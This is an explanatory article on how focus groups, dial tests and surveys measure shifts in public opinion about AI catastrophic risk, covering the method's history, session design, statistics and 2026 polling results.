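# Focus groups on AI risk: how arguments for and against, and endorsements, shift public opinion

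## What is a focus group, and what can it show about opinion?

A focus group is a discussion in which a moderator leads recruited participants, usually six to twelve, through a set topic. Companies, political campaigns and social scientists use focus groups to learn what people think about a product, a candidate or a public question, and why. Some researchers now use them to study opinion on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). These risks range from lost jobs and fraud to catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Participants hear arguments for and against worrying about AI, and sometimes learn which scientists or public figures hold each view, while the researchers watch whether anyone changes their mind.

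Most people have had little reason to think about AI risk, which makes their opinions hard to measure. Poll respondents answer within seconds, and they tend to give an answer even when they have no view. When survey researchers have asked about policies that do not exist, a sizeable minority of respondents have given an opinion. Researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions or non-attitudes. Offering a "don't know" option sharply reduces their number, but many questionnaires leave it out. Polling on AI is harder still because the term is so broad that one respondent may be picturing a chatbot and another a weapon. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey research, that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing.

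A person who tells a pollster that AI is "somewhat likely" to end in disaster may have held that view for years or formed it while reading the question. In a focus group, the same person has to explain why they think so and then hear what the others think of their reasons.

That exchange between participants sets the method apart. Tadajewski's history of the technique, *Focus Groups*, starts from the sociologist David Morgan's 1996 definition: a focus group "collects data through group interaction on a topic determined by the researcher". *What about N?*, a study of how researchers report the size of their groups, distinguishes this from an ordinary group interview, in which the interviewer talks mainly with each person in turn, whereas a focus group emphasises what participants say to one another. *Conducting Focus Groups*, a practical guide from Innovations for Poverty Action, recommends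 the method because it lets the researcher see opinions form and change in a group, while an interview captures one person's view in isolation.

*How to use and assess qualitative research methods* lists several drawbacks of the group setting: the researcher has less control than in an interview, some participants get less of a say than others, and participants may gradually come to agree or defer to the group's more powerful members. People may also keep quiet about things they would say in a one-on-one interview.

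### From radio research to the dial test

By 1926, the sociologist Emory Bogardus was using group interviews to study how distant Americans felt from people of other nations and races. He noticed that two people would often give contradictory answers to the same question. "At once each would feel called upon to defend his position", he wrote, and in doing so each described experiences and made arguments that had not come up before. Few sociologists took up the idea.

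The modern focus group grew out of radio research. In 1937 Paul Lazarsfeld, who directed an academic office of radio research, and Frank Stanton, a researcher at the broadcaster CBS, started work on a machine called the program analyzer. Time's *Radio*, a magazine report on their first four years with it, describes how it worked. Listeners each held two buttons, and pressed the right-hand one when they liked what they heard and the left-hand one when they disliked it. Each press jogged a pen on a paper tape that moved about an inch every five seconds, so the researchers could match each reaction to a line of the script. Afterwards they interviewed the listeners about their reasons.

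The interviews were necessary because the tape showed that people approved of a scene but not why. One man had strongly approved of a scene about President Roosevelt's fight against polio. When the researchers asked him why, they learned that he was interested in the weather and the scene mentioned fog.

On 23 November 1941 Lazarsfeld brought his colleague Robert Merton to a studio where listeners were trying out broadcasts meant to raise wartime morale. Merton thought the interviewer was doing it badly. Tadajewski recounts that he passed Lazarsfeld notes complaining that the man was steering the answers and failing to ask about the particular moments when people had pressed their buttons. Lazarsfeld asked him to take the next group. Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, credits Lazarsfeld with the group and Merton with the open style of questioning that made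 it a qualitative method. Tadajewski objects that this leaves out Herta Herzog, a researcher then married to Lazarsfeld, who had been conducting individual and group interviews since 1933 and who, in his view, has the better claim to have been first.

Merton and Patricia Kendall described the procedure in a 1946 article, "The Focused Interview". The researcher first analyses the content of the film or broadcast, works out what effects it might have, and writes a guide to the questions. During the interview that follows, the interviewer mostly listens. Merton and Kendall particularly disliked vague answers. If a listener called a programme "unpleasant", the interviewer had to find out what the listener meant, what other feelings came with it and what it brought to mind. The same applies when a group has just heard a speech on AI and calls it "scary", which could mean that the speaker was convincing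 or that he sounded unhinged.

The button machine led to later devices. Time's *Television* described a survey company that invited passers-by in Los Angeles to previews of new series, where they turned a dial between "very dull" and "very good", while CBS kept using buttons. The dial test is similar. Participants turn a dial or move a slider to rate a message moment by moment as it plays. Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, traces the Perception Analyzer, the handset behind the moving graphs that CNN showed during American presidential debates, directly back to the program analyzer. He also repeats a warning from John Baggaley, who studied such devices in the 1980s and once had to stop a television producer from firing a presenter whose appearances drew low ratings. The audience had rated the presenter's appeal, which was little evidence of whether he taught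 them anything. A dip in the curve during a speech about human extinction is just as easy to misread, because it may reflect disbelief, dislike of the speaker, or the discomfort of someone who is starting to believe him.

For several decades, focus groups were used mostly in business. Lazarsfeld's students and co-workers introduced them to advertising, and Krueger and Casey, in *Designing and Conducting Focus Group Interviews*, date their use by market researchers to the 1950s. Social scientists had forgotten the method so thoroughly that in 1984 Morgan and a co-author presented it to them as a new one invented in marketing. Merton corrected this in 1987. In 1988, Richard Krueger and Morgan each published a handbook that taught the method to people with no other training in it. Government agencies, charities and public health organisations also adopted it, and Morgan reports that by 2020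 more than 5,000 social science articles a year mentioned focus groups.

### Polls, experiments, juries and Deliberative Polls

Few published focus groups have presented participants with both sides of the argument about AI risk. Much of the evidence on whether people change their minds therefore comes from other kinds of study, each of which addresses a somewhat different question.

Pollsters ask a large sample, often a thousand people or more, the same questions to estimate how many people in the population would give each answer. They can follow a trend by repeating a question over several years. But they learn little about people's reasons beyond those the questionnaire offers as options, and when the results change between polls, they cannot determine why from the polls alone.

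A survey experiment is the strongest design for showing that an argument changes opinion and by how much. Researchers randomly assign respondents to different messages, and a control group gets no message or an irrelevant one. Because the assignment is random, the researchers can attribute a difference in the average answers to the messages. The usual weakness is that each respondent reads a paragraph or watches a short video alone, answers some questions and leaves, with no one to discuss the message with. The researchers seldom find out what objections the respondent had.

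In a citizens' jury, organisers pick a dozen or two people as a rough cross-section of the community. The jurors spend several days on one question, hear and cross-examine witnesses, and write recommendations. These show what ordinary people may conclude after studying a subject together. Unlike a focus group, a citizens' jury aims at a joint verdict, and it is hard to tell from that verdict which evidence or which juror was decisive.

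The political scientist James Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll, which combines a survey with a discussion. A random sample, typically of a few hundred people, fills in a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, talks in small moderated groups, questions experts and then fills in the questionnaire again. The second set of answers is an estimate of what the public would think if it had the time and the information. Most of the public has neither, so those answers are a poor guide to what people think today or how they would vote next month. Unless the organisers also survey a control group, they cannot rule out that opinion would have changed anyway.

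A focus group, by comparison, can reveal the reasons people give and how they may react to a message, but it cannot estimate how common those reasons and reactions are in a population. Suppose that three members of a group of eight become convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of the population who would do the same would run from about 9 to 76 per cent. They are not a random sample, since recruiters choose people who fit a description and are willing to come. Their responses are also not independent, because they listen to each other, and one persuasive participant may account for all three changes of mind. Having participants record their reactions with a dial produces precise-looking numbers but solves none of these problems. According to Mitchell, a dial group usually has fewer than 100 people,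 often chosen on a loose criterion such as being undecided voters in Ohio.

Merton held to this restriction all his life. He wrote in 1987 that his wartime team had treated its group interviews as "sources of new ideas and new hypotheses", which surveys then had to check. Morgan finds the demand for a follow-up survey old-fashioned, and points out that social scientists now accept qualitative findings as valuable in their own right. But he grants that Merton's worry was about how widespread a reaction is, so their positions are closer than they sound. Good focus groups may be enough for a researcher who wants to know why people distrust warnings about AI, but a researcher who claims that a warning wins over a third of the public needs a survey.

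### Four things an opinion shift can mean

A participant who says "you've changed my mind" may mean any of several things. Social psychologists separate beliefs, which link a thing to an attribute, from attitudes, which are leanings for or against it. *The Psychology of Public Opinion* gives the claim that capital punishment deters crime as an example of a belief. Dreksler and colleagues divide attitudes further into what people think, what they feel and how they act, and stress that none of these translates directly into the others. For AI risk, it helps to distinguish four kinds of shift.

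The first is a change of belief, in this case about how likely a catastrophe is. For example, a participant might arrive thinking there is a 1 in 100 chance that AI will cause human extinction, and leave thinking the chance is 1 in 10. In debates about AI, people call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

People can become more worried about AI without changing their estimate of the risk. Someone may have believed for years that advanced AI could go badly wrong, but start to feel uneasy only when another participant talks about what it would mean for her children. The reverse also happens, when someone raises his estimate but doesn't worry more because he thinks there is nothing he can do about it.

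A policy preference is a view about what governments or companies should do, such as whether the law should require developers to let outside experts test a powerful system before release. People can form these preferences for different reasons. A participant who finds talk of extinction absurd may want the tests to guard against fraud or faulty medical advice. Another may think the danger is real and still oppose a national pause in AI development because they think rival countries would carry on.

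Priority is how important a person considers the issue compared with other issues. A woman may think a catastrophe is fairly likely, worry about it and favour strict testing, but still name rent and hospital waiting times when the moderator asks what the government should deal with first. Of the four, priority probably matters most to how she votes, and researchers can infer almost nothing about it from her agreement with a statement about AI.

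Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. They found that the vast majority of questions in public opinion surveys asked about the thinking side of attitudes, and far fewer asked about feelings or behaviour. The choice of question can affect whether an argument appears to have worked. For example, a group might hear a warning and a rebuttal and finish with the same estimate of the danger as before, but with more support for testing rules. A researcher who had asked only about the danger would report no change of opinion, while one who had asked only about the rules would report a success.

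## How is a focus group with arguments for and against run, and how is a shift measured?

Researchers have no standard protocol for presenting both sides of the argument about AI risk to a focus group, but they can borrow most of one from sessions with swing voters, experiments on televised debates and market research. The order of the steps matters because once participants have heard an argument, or each other's opinions of it, researchers can no longer find out how they would have answered beforehand.

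### From recruitment to debriefing

Weeks before a session, a recruitment questionnaire determines who is invited. The *Swing Voter Project*, a monthly series of online groups run by Engagious, an American firm that tests political and business messages, admits only people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and Donald Trump in 2024 and who live in the seven most competitive states. A questionnaire for an AI study would ask about age, sex, education and voting, how often the person uses AI, and how worried they already are. Organisers would also turn away anyone who works for an AI company, since the other participants would probably defer to them. It would also be useful to ask whether the person has come across the arguments before. Few researchers have studied how people with different levels of prior familiarity update their beliefs, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After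 a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard talk about the dangers of superintelligence.

The recruiter then sorts people into groups whose members have something in common. People tend to speak more freely among others like themselves, and the researcher can compare one kind of group with another. *What Influences Saturation?* (Hennink, Kaiser and Weber, 2019) drew on a diabetes study that separated men from women and people under 40 from those over 40, and gave each group a moderator of its own sex. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) came from separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Researchers can also sort people by how worried they already are about AI, so that one worried person does not have to defend their view against a group of sceptics. However, members of a like-minded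 group hear fewer objections from one another.

Selecting participants on one characteristic leaves the others to chance. NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready* (2026) covered two of the swing-voter groups. All 12 participants had switched from Biden to Trump, but seven called themselves independents, four Republicans and one a Democrat, which made them more Republican-leaning than the groups in earlier months. A difference between their answers and those of earlier groups could reflect a change in opinion or just a different mix of participants.

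Before anyone discusses AI, each participant answers the main questions in private, on paper or on a screen. These answers are the baseline, and the researcher later repeats the questions in exactly the same words. A study that measures belief, worry, policy preference and priority needs a question for each. Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, handed out their first questionnaire as people arrived to watch a British election debate, before the experimenter had welcomed them. Audiences at student debates were already recording their opinions before and after the debate in the early twentieth century, on a paper ballot that Mitchell reproduces.

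The moderator usually opens with an easy question. In the groups that NPR's *Meet 'double disapprovers'* (2024) transcribed, Rich Thau, the president of Engagious, asked for the first word that came to mind about President Biden. He checked that everyone had a word ready before anyone spoke, which made it harder to copy a neighbour. The answers included "struggling", "senile" and "patriotic". Thau then asked what, if anything, they liked about Biden and Trump. One participant, Eugene, said he liked Trump no longer being president. When Thau told him the question was serious, Eugene changed his answer to "nothing". The first-word exercise also works with "artificial intelligence", and it shows the researcher what people picture before they hear the scripts.

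Next the group hears the case for worry and the case against it. The two scripts should be about equally long and equally well written, and the same person should read both, or the researcher may measure which speaker people preferred. Half the groups should hear the case against first, because the order can affect the result. Everyone then answers the baseline questions again, still in private and before discussing what they heard. The difference from the baseline gives the change over both cases together. To measure the effect of each case separately, the researcher also has to ask the questions between the two, though people may be reluctant to contradict an answer they wrote down ten minutes earlier.

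The moderator waits until this point to reveal who holds each view. The endorsements should give names and positions but no new reasons, so that any further change does not come from a new argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows why it is useful to keep endorsements separate from arguments. In that survey, the argument from expert opinion did worst of the arguments for AI risk. The researchers could not have found this out if they had mentioned a famous scientist in every argument. After the endorsements, participants answer privately for a third time. The difference between their second and third answers measures the change after the endorsements, although participants have also had more time to think and have now seen the same question three times.

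The open discussion is the last main step because it influences any answers given after it. The moderator asks who changed an answer, what prompted the change, and which passages people did not believe. Reactions often have more than one part. NPR's swing voters saw a quotation in which Trump said that in dealing with Iran he did not think about Americans' finances, only about keeping Iran from having a nuclear weapon. Leslie B. was glad that he was concerned about the weapon, but asked about people who needed to put food on the table. An approval score would not have shown that she accepted his aim but objected to what he had left out. To measure the effect of the discussion itself, the researcher needs to collect a fourth private answer before participants leave.

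Finally, the moderator debriefs the group. Davis and his colleagues had told their participants that the experiment was about memory. Afterwards they asked whether anyone had suspected a trick, then explained the study's real purpose. In a session on AI, the moderator should say who paid for it, which claims experts dispute, and whether the researchers edited or invented any of the material. Some participants will have learned during the session that some scientists fear human extinction, and they should not leave believing an invented quotation.

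### What the dial records

Some researchers add a dial test while the scripts play. *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group*, a page from Dialsmith, which sells the Perception Analyzer, describes a scale from 0 to 100, with neutral in the middle, on which participants rate how much they agree with or like what they are hearing at that moment. The equipment reads every dial once a second and plots the average as a moving line. Online versions replace the handset with buttons beneath the video. itracks' *What is Dial Testing?* describes an online version in which observers see each participant as a coloured dot and the average as a line.

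The researcher can also draw a separate line for each subgroup. Participants answer ordinary questions on the same dial, for instance by choosing 1 for female and 2 for male. Dialsmith's *what is dial testing* explains that the researcher can then divide the moment-to-moment ratings by the answers to any of these questions. An AI study might plot one line for people who answered "worried" at baseline and another for everyone else. If a passage about job losses raises both lines and a passage about extinction raises only the first, the extinction passage appealed mainly to people who already agreed with it.

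Averages of small groups are easy to misread. If four people in a group of eight set their dials to 90 and the other four set theirs to 10, the average line sits at 50, as it would if all eight were indifferent. One person who turns their dial from 50 to 90 raises the line for the whole group by five points and the line for their subgroup of four by ten.

Participants should not see the line that tracks their group's ratings, because they would partly be reacting to it. Dialsmith's *CUTTING-EDGE QUAL* promotes the dial as a cure for groupthink, provided people know the group cannot immediately see their ratings. Davis and colleagues had 150 students in two lecture theatres watch the last British election debate of 2010 live, with an added line that supposedly came from undecided voters. An experimenter actually controlled the line from his office, favouring Gordon Brown in one theatre and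 Nick Clegg in the other. Where the line favoured Brown, 47 per cent of students thought he had won and 35 per cent chose Clegg. In the other theatre, 79 per cent chose Clegg and 9 per cent Brown.

Even when the line is hidden and the ratings are honest, the dial does not record changes of opinion. A participant who has feared AI for years will turn the dial to 95 when a speaker warns about it, and will leave with the same opinion. Another may agree with every word of a passage about testing medical equipment, rate it highly, and still see no reason to test chatbots. Ratings also depend on what came just before. Baggaley, whose doubts about such devices Mitchell repeats, observed that a passage may be rated lower because it follows several unpopular ones, while a weak moment in a popular programme may escape a low rating. To find a change of opinion, the researcher has to compare each person's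 private answers from before and after. The dial helps the researcher decide what to ask participants about in the discussion.

### From transcript to themes

A group usually talks for 60 to 90 minutes, which produces a long transcript. To analyse it, researchers attach short labels, called codes, to passages. They choose some codes in advance from the discussion guide, such as "regulation", and add others for topics that participants raise themselves. A theme is a broader pattern that may include several codes. For example, "my job", "my daughter's degree" and "nobody will need accountants" could all fall under a theme about losing one's place in the economy.

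In the diabetes study that Hennink and colleagues examined, analysts read the transcripts closely, and two of them had to verify each issue before it entered the codebook, which eventually held 50 codes. Every code had a name, a definition, instructions for applying it and an example. Concrete codes such as "food taste" were fairly simple. "Denial" required more judgement because it covered both people who refused a test and people who rejected a diagnosis. An AI study will have many codes that require this kind of judgement. For example, a participant who says "I suppose we'll all be dead by then" may be afraid, resigned or joking.

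Two coders therefore label the same sample of transcript separately and compare the results. In the diabetes study they resolved their discrepancies before coding the rest. The simplest measure is the percentage of passages on which they agree, but this overstates their consistency when a code is rare. If two coders each apply "resignation" to 10 passages out of 100, and agree on only 5 of those, they also agree that 85 passages do not show it, so their total agreement is 90 per cent. Two people who each labelled 10 passages at random would agree on about 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so these two coders need a clearer definition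 of resignation.

A focus-group study reaches saturation when new groups stop adding themes. For a long time, researchers mostly guessed how many groups that would take, or did not explain their choice. Of the 220 focus-group studies that *What about N?* reviewed, 183 gave no reason for the number of groups. Textbooks generally recommended two to five groups for each category of participant, as a rule of thumb.

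In *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?*, Guest, Namey and McKenna (2017) examined how many groups are needed to find the themes in a topic, using 40 focus groups about how African American men in Durham, North Carolina, looked after their health. They recorded when each theme first appeared, then shuffled the groups to check that their order did not affect the result. According to Hennink and colleagues' account, the first group produced 64 per cent of the themes, the first three 84 per cent and the first six 90 per cent. Three groups were enough to find all the most common themes.

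Those numbers assume similar participants and a shared discussion guide. *Riddle me this*, FHI 360's summary of its own research, specifies three to six groups for each sub-population of interest. A study that separates conservatives from liberals and men from women has four sub-populations, and would need 12 to 24 groups. Hennink and colleagues needed fewer groups. In their data, one group per category identified the issues, a second gave a fuller understanding of them, and further groups added little. In the diabetes study, four groups were enough to find the range of issues, but more were needed to understand what participants meant by them.

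Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to any attempt to put a number on saturation in thematic analysis. Their objection has some merit, since a researcher who read the same 40 transcripts for signs of distrust rather than for health habits would list different themes, and might need more or fewer transcripts to find them all. Still, Guest and colleagues' result is useful for planning, because it suggests that a handful of groups can uncover most of the reasons that one kind of person gives. It doesn't show how many people are needed to measure a shift in opinion.

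### Counting a shift among 32 people

In an invented example, a researcher recruits 32 people and divides them into four groups of eight. Each person says privately, before the session and again after hearing the arguments for and against, whether they are worried about a catastrophe from AI. The number who are worried rises from 14 to 20, because 9 people become worried and 3 stop being worried. The other 20 people give the same answer both times.

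| | Worried after | Not worried after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worried before** | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| **Not worried before** | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **Total** | 20 | 12 | 32 |

The net shift is the share who moved towards worry minus the share who moved away from it, which is (9 − 3) / 32, or about 19 percentage points. The gross shift is the share who moved at all, which is (9 + 3) / 32, or 37.5 per cent. A researcher who reports only that worry rose from 44 to 63 per cent leaves out the three people the session reassured. If 12 people had moved each way, the net shift would have been zero even though three-quarters of the group had changed their answer.

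Could a net shift of 19 points be luck? The usual test for before-and-after answers with two options is McNemar's. It sets aside the 20 people who did not move, since they favour neither direction, and asks whether the 12 who did move split more unevenly than chance would explain. If the session had no tendency to push people either way, each mover would be as likely to go up as down, like a tossed coin. Twelve coins can fall in 2¹², or 4,096, equally likely ways. The number of ways to get three or fewer moves down is

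1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299,

for none, one, two and three respectively. Dividing 299 by 4,096 gives 0.073. An equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the researcher doubles the figure. The two-sided p-value is 0.146, or about 0.15. In other words, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15 per cent of the time even if the session had no overall tendency. By the customary threshold of 5 per cent, the result is not statistically significant. It is also fragile. If just one of the three people who moved down had moved up instead, the p-value would have been 0.039, and the researcher might have announced a finding.

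Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue against using this exact version of the test because it is too conservative and so misses real changes. Its false-alarm rate is meant to be at most 5 per cent, but in their calculations it was barely above 3 per cent even with 100 participants. They recommend the mid-p test, a variant that counts only half the probability of the split that occurred. In the example, this lowers the p-value to 0.092. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5 per cent in the 9,595 scenarios they checked.

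Changing the test does not make up for a small sample. Fagerland and colleagues also calculated how many participants a study needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. With the mid-p test, the average was 43 for a change of 25 percentage points and 104 for a change of 15. They caution against using these averages to plan a particular study, because the number needed varies with the circumstances. But 32 people are too few to reliably detect a shift of 19 points.

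Both versions of the test also treat the 32 participants as independent, although people in the same group shared a moderator and a room even before they began talking. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike people in the same group are than people in different groups. It is 0 when belonging to the same group makes no difference and 1 when everyone in a group responds identically.

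Medical researchers meet the same problem when they sample patients from a few clinics, and they correct for it with the design effect. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula, in which m is the number of people per group and ICC the intraclass correlation:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

With eight people per group and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7. Dividing 32 by 1.7 gives an effective sample of about 19, so the session gives about as much information as 19 people who had never met. If the correlation were 1, the effective sample would be four, one for each group. According to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, ignoring such clustering generally produces p-values that are too small and confidence intervals that are too narrow. In the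 example, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the net shift runs from −1 to 39 points if the researcher treats participants as independent, and from −8 to 45 points after correcting for clustering.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and four groups are too few to estimate the true value reliably. Researchers can lower it somewhat by collecting answers privately before the discussion, since these should be less alike than answers given afterward. Splitting the same 32 people into eight groups of four would also help, lowering the design effect to 1.3 and raising the effective sample to about 25, but it would double the number of sessions to moderate.

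## What do people say about AI risk before they hear any arguments?

Participants in a focus group on AI already know something about the subject. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey report, 76 per cent of American adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI by the summer of 2026. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Answers from that month are a fair baseline for a session held then, but they already include people's reactions to the news.

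### What pollsters asked in 2026

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September for the news outlet Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a "significant" risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. These answers total 63 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The total was 70 per cent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent among Trump voters. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent of each group chose "almost certain". The groups differed mainly over "significant", which 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters chose.

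The majority depends on counting the people who said "moderate", and other pollsters got very different totals when they asked about the same danger in different words. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by the research firm Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, in which respondents rated several possible consequences of AI, including extinction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 3,008 registered voters were asked how likely extinction was.

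| Poll (2026) | Milder answers included | Stronger answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Public First, 13–15 September | 63% at least a moderate risk | 37% significant risk or almost certain |
| Ipsos, October | – | 33% high risk |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | – | 27% likely |

The figures in the right-hand column are fairly close together, considering that the pollsters used different questions and samples. Roughly a third of Americans give a strong answer about human extinction however the question is worded. Another quarter to a third choose a milder answer when the questionnaire offers one, and it is hard to know how seriously they mean it. A campaigner could still quote 73 per cent and an opponent 27 per cent, both from real polls.

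Questions about the pace of AI are less dramatic and give steadier results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

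The September warnings probably did not create that majority, because YouGov (2026) had already found 65 per cent saying "too quickly" in a poll for The Economist that ended on 1 June. Republicans were less likely to give that answer in AP-NORC's poll than in YouGov's (54 per cent against 66), while Democrats were more likely to (76 per cent against 71). President Trump spent September rejecting calls to slow down, and some Republicans may have followed him, but the gap may equally have come from differences in how the two organisations recruit people.

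Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI development, because AI is already "good enough" and a pause would reduce the risks, and continuing it, because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Forty-eight per cent chose the pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. Neither option fitted people who wanted a pause but didn't think today's AI was good enough, or people who wanted to slow development without stopping it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent of respondents wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted to slow down. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was also that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Some of the 48 per cent would probably have chosen a slowdown if Public First had offered one.

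An older question shows how wording can introduce an argument into a baseline. In 2023 YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, and quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine per cent supported the pause and 13 per cent opposed it. Before answering, respondents had heard an endorsement and a reason to support the pause, but nothing from the other side. A researcher who opened a session with this wording would give participants part of the case for worry before recording their initial views.

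### What people say when they choose the words

The Swing Voter Project runs monthly focus groups with people who voted for Biden and then for Trump. In August 2025, it held its first long discussion of AI in more than two years. Sago, then a partner in the project, describes the 11 participants, all from Georgia, in *Swing Voters Project, August 2025* (2025). All but one had used AI, and five used ChatGPT at least weekly. Eight called themselves supporters of AI and three called themselves opponents.

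The moderator asked participants what they hoped for from AI and what worried them. One hoped it would cure cancer, and another wanted it to take over cleaning, errands and email. Several worries were as extreme as any found in polls. One participant said "It destroys humanity", and another feared that AI would "take over the world" and kill jobs. Others mentioned trading bots crashing the financial markets, or machines becoming sentient. Sago doesn't say how many people raised each point, but it calls only one worry about AI unanimous, that artificial companions would replace human friends. The economy dominated the session as a whole, and all 11 participants said they were more anxious about it than in January.

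In one group of 11, at least one person brought up the end of humanity without hearing a script about it, though only after a moderator had asked for worries. At most three of the 11 were opponents, so most of the group could hear or voice such fears and still consider themselves in favour of AI.

The project continued in 2026 with NPR as a partner and a different recruiter, Nelson Recruiting. *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters* (Lopez, Liasson and colleagues, 2026) lists broad concern about AI and the spread of data centres as one of the five. A data centre can be built near people's homes and raise their electricity bills. In Georgia, seven of the 11 participants had heard about the environmental impact of data centres, and one partly blamed them for a power bill that had doubled. Nationally, Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own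 area rose from 49 per cent in February and March 2026 to 61 per cent in June and July.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports open answers from a larger sample. The firm questioned 1,087 American adults between 23 March and 3 April, then transcribed and categorised their spoken replies. It calls this a "focus poll", but respondents spoke alone, with no one to challenge them or ask what they meant.

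Its first question was simply how people feel about artificial intelligence, which makes it the cleanest baseline of the set. The largest group, 33 per cent, were "concerned but mixed". A 52-year-old man from Ohio called AI "scary and intriguing at the same time" and said he was using it more and more. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs, and misinformation and deepfakes. Extinction was not among them, although a few people said that even the people building AI did not seem to feel in control of it.

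Most of the later questions contain an argument. After hearing an AI executive's claim that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, 48 per cent of respondents expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. Respondents also heard Elon Musk's claim that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and were then asked whether they trusted him to manage the risk. A majority did not, and several pointed out that he was building the technology he warned about.

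The questions on war show how much such framing can matter. Respondents first heard that Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted the company. They leaned against using AI in war. They then heard that the military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran at a speed impossible without it, and a plurality approved. Slingshot Strategies attributes the change to the move from an abstract question to a specific one. That may be part of the explanation, but people were also responding to one-sided messages, first with a reason to object and then with a reason to approve, so neither answer shows what they thought beforehand.

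### Why some people reject the warning

People running a fair session also need to know what unconvinced people think, but polls rarely ask them. The best evidence is from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by scientists and company leaders. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed.

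Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed another 1,101 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to explain their answers. It coded the comments of the 342 who disagreed with the statement, and a comment could receive more than one code.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
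| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control it | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it (not sentient, for instance) | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The largest group of respondents thought other problems should take priority over AI. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and others named climate change, which the statement had not mentioned. Respondents younger than the median were more likely than older ones to cite other priorities (43 per cent did, against 28 per cent). People who said AI was not a threat yet often treated that as settling the matter, without explaining why a future danger needs no preparation. One wrote that Siri could not even take down his text messages reliably. Those who trusted in human control mostly thought that a machine can do only what someone has programmed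 it to do, or asked why nobody could just switch it off.

The statement probably inflated the first figure, because it compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war and many people objected to the comparison. Rethink Priorities points out that those people might still support action on AI. It also warns that people often don't know why they hold a view and may supply a reason afterwards, so answering their stated objection might not change their minds. The coding is slightly less reliable because the second coder reviewed the first coder's labels instead of labeling the responses from scratch. The sample was not weighted to match the population.

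Even so, the ranking is useful to anyone writing the case against worry. The script should first argue that other problems are more urgent, then that extinction is implausible and any danger is far off, before turning to human control and the benefits of AI. The argument about timing needs the most revision, since a complaint about Siri in 2023 is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Jokes about Hollywood deserve a line at most, because only about ten of the 342 dismissed the warning as science fiction. Worried people also mention films. A 62-year-old woman from Florida told Slingshot that "it never ends well" in the movies, which was part of why she opposed AI in war.

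### Why a poll and a group can seem to disagree

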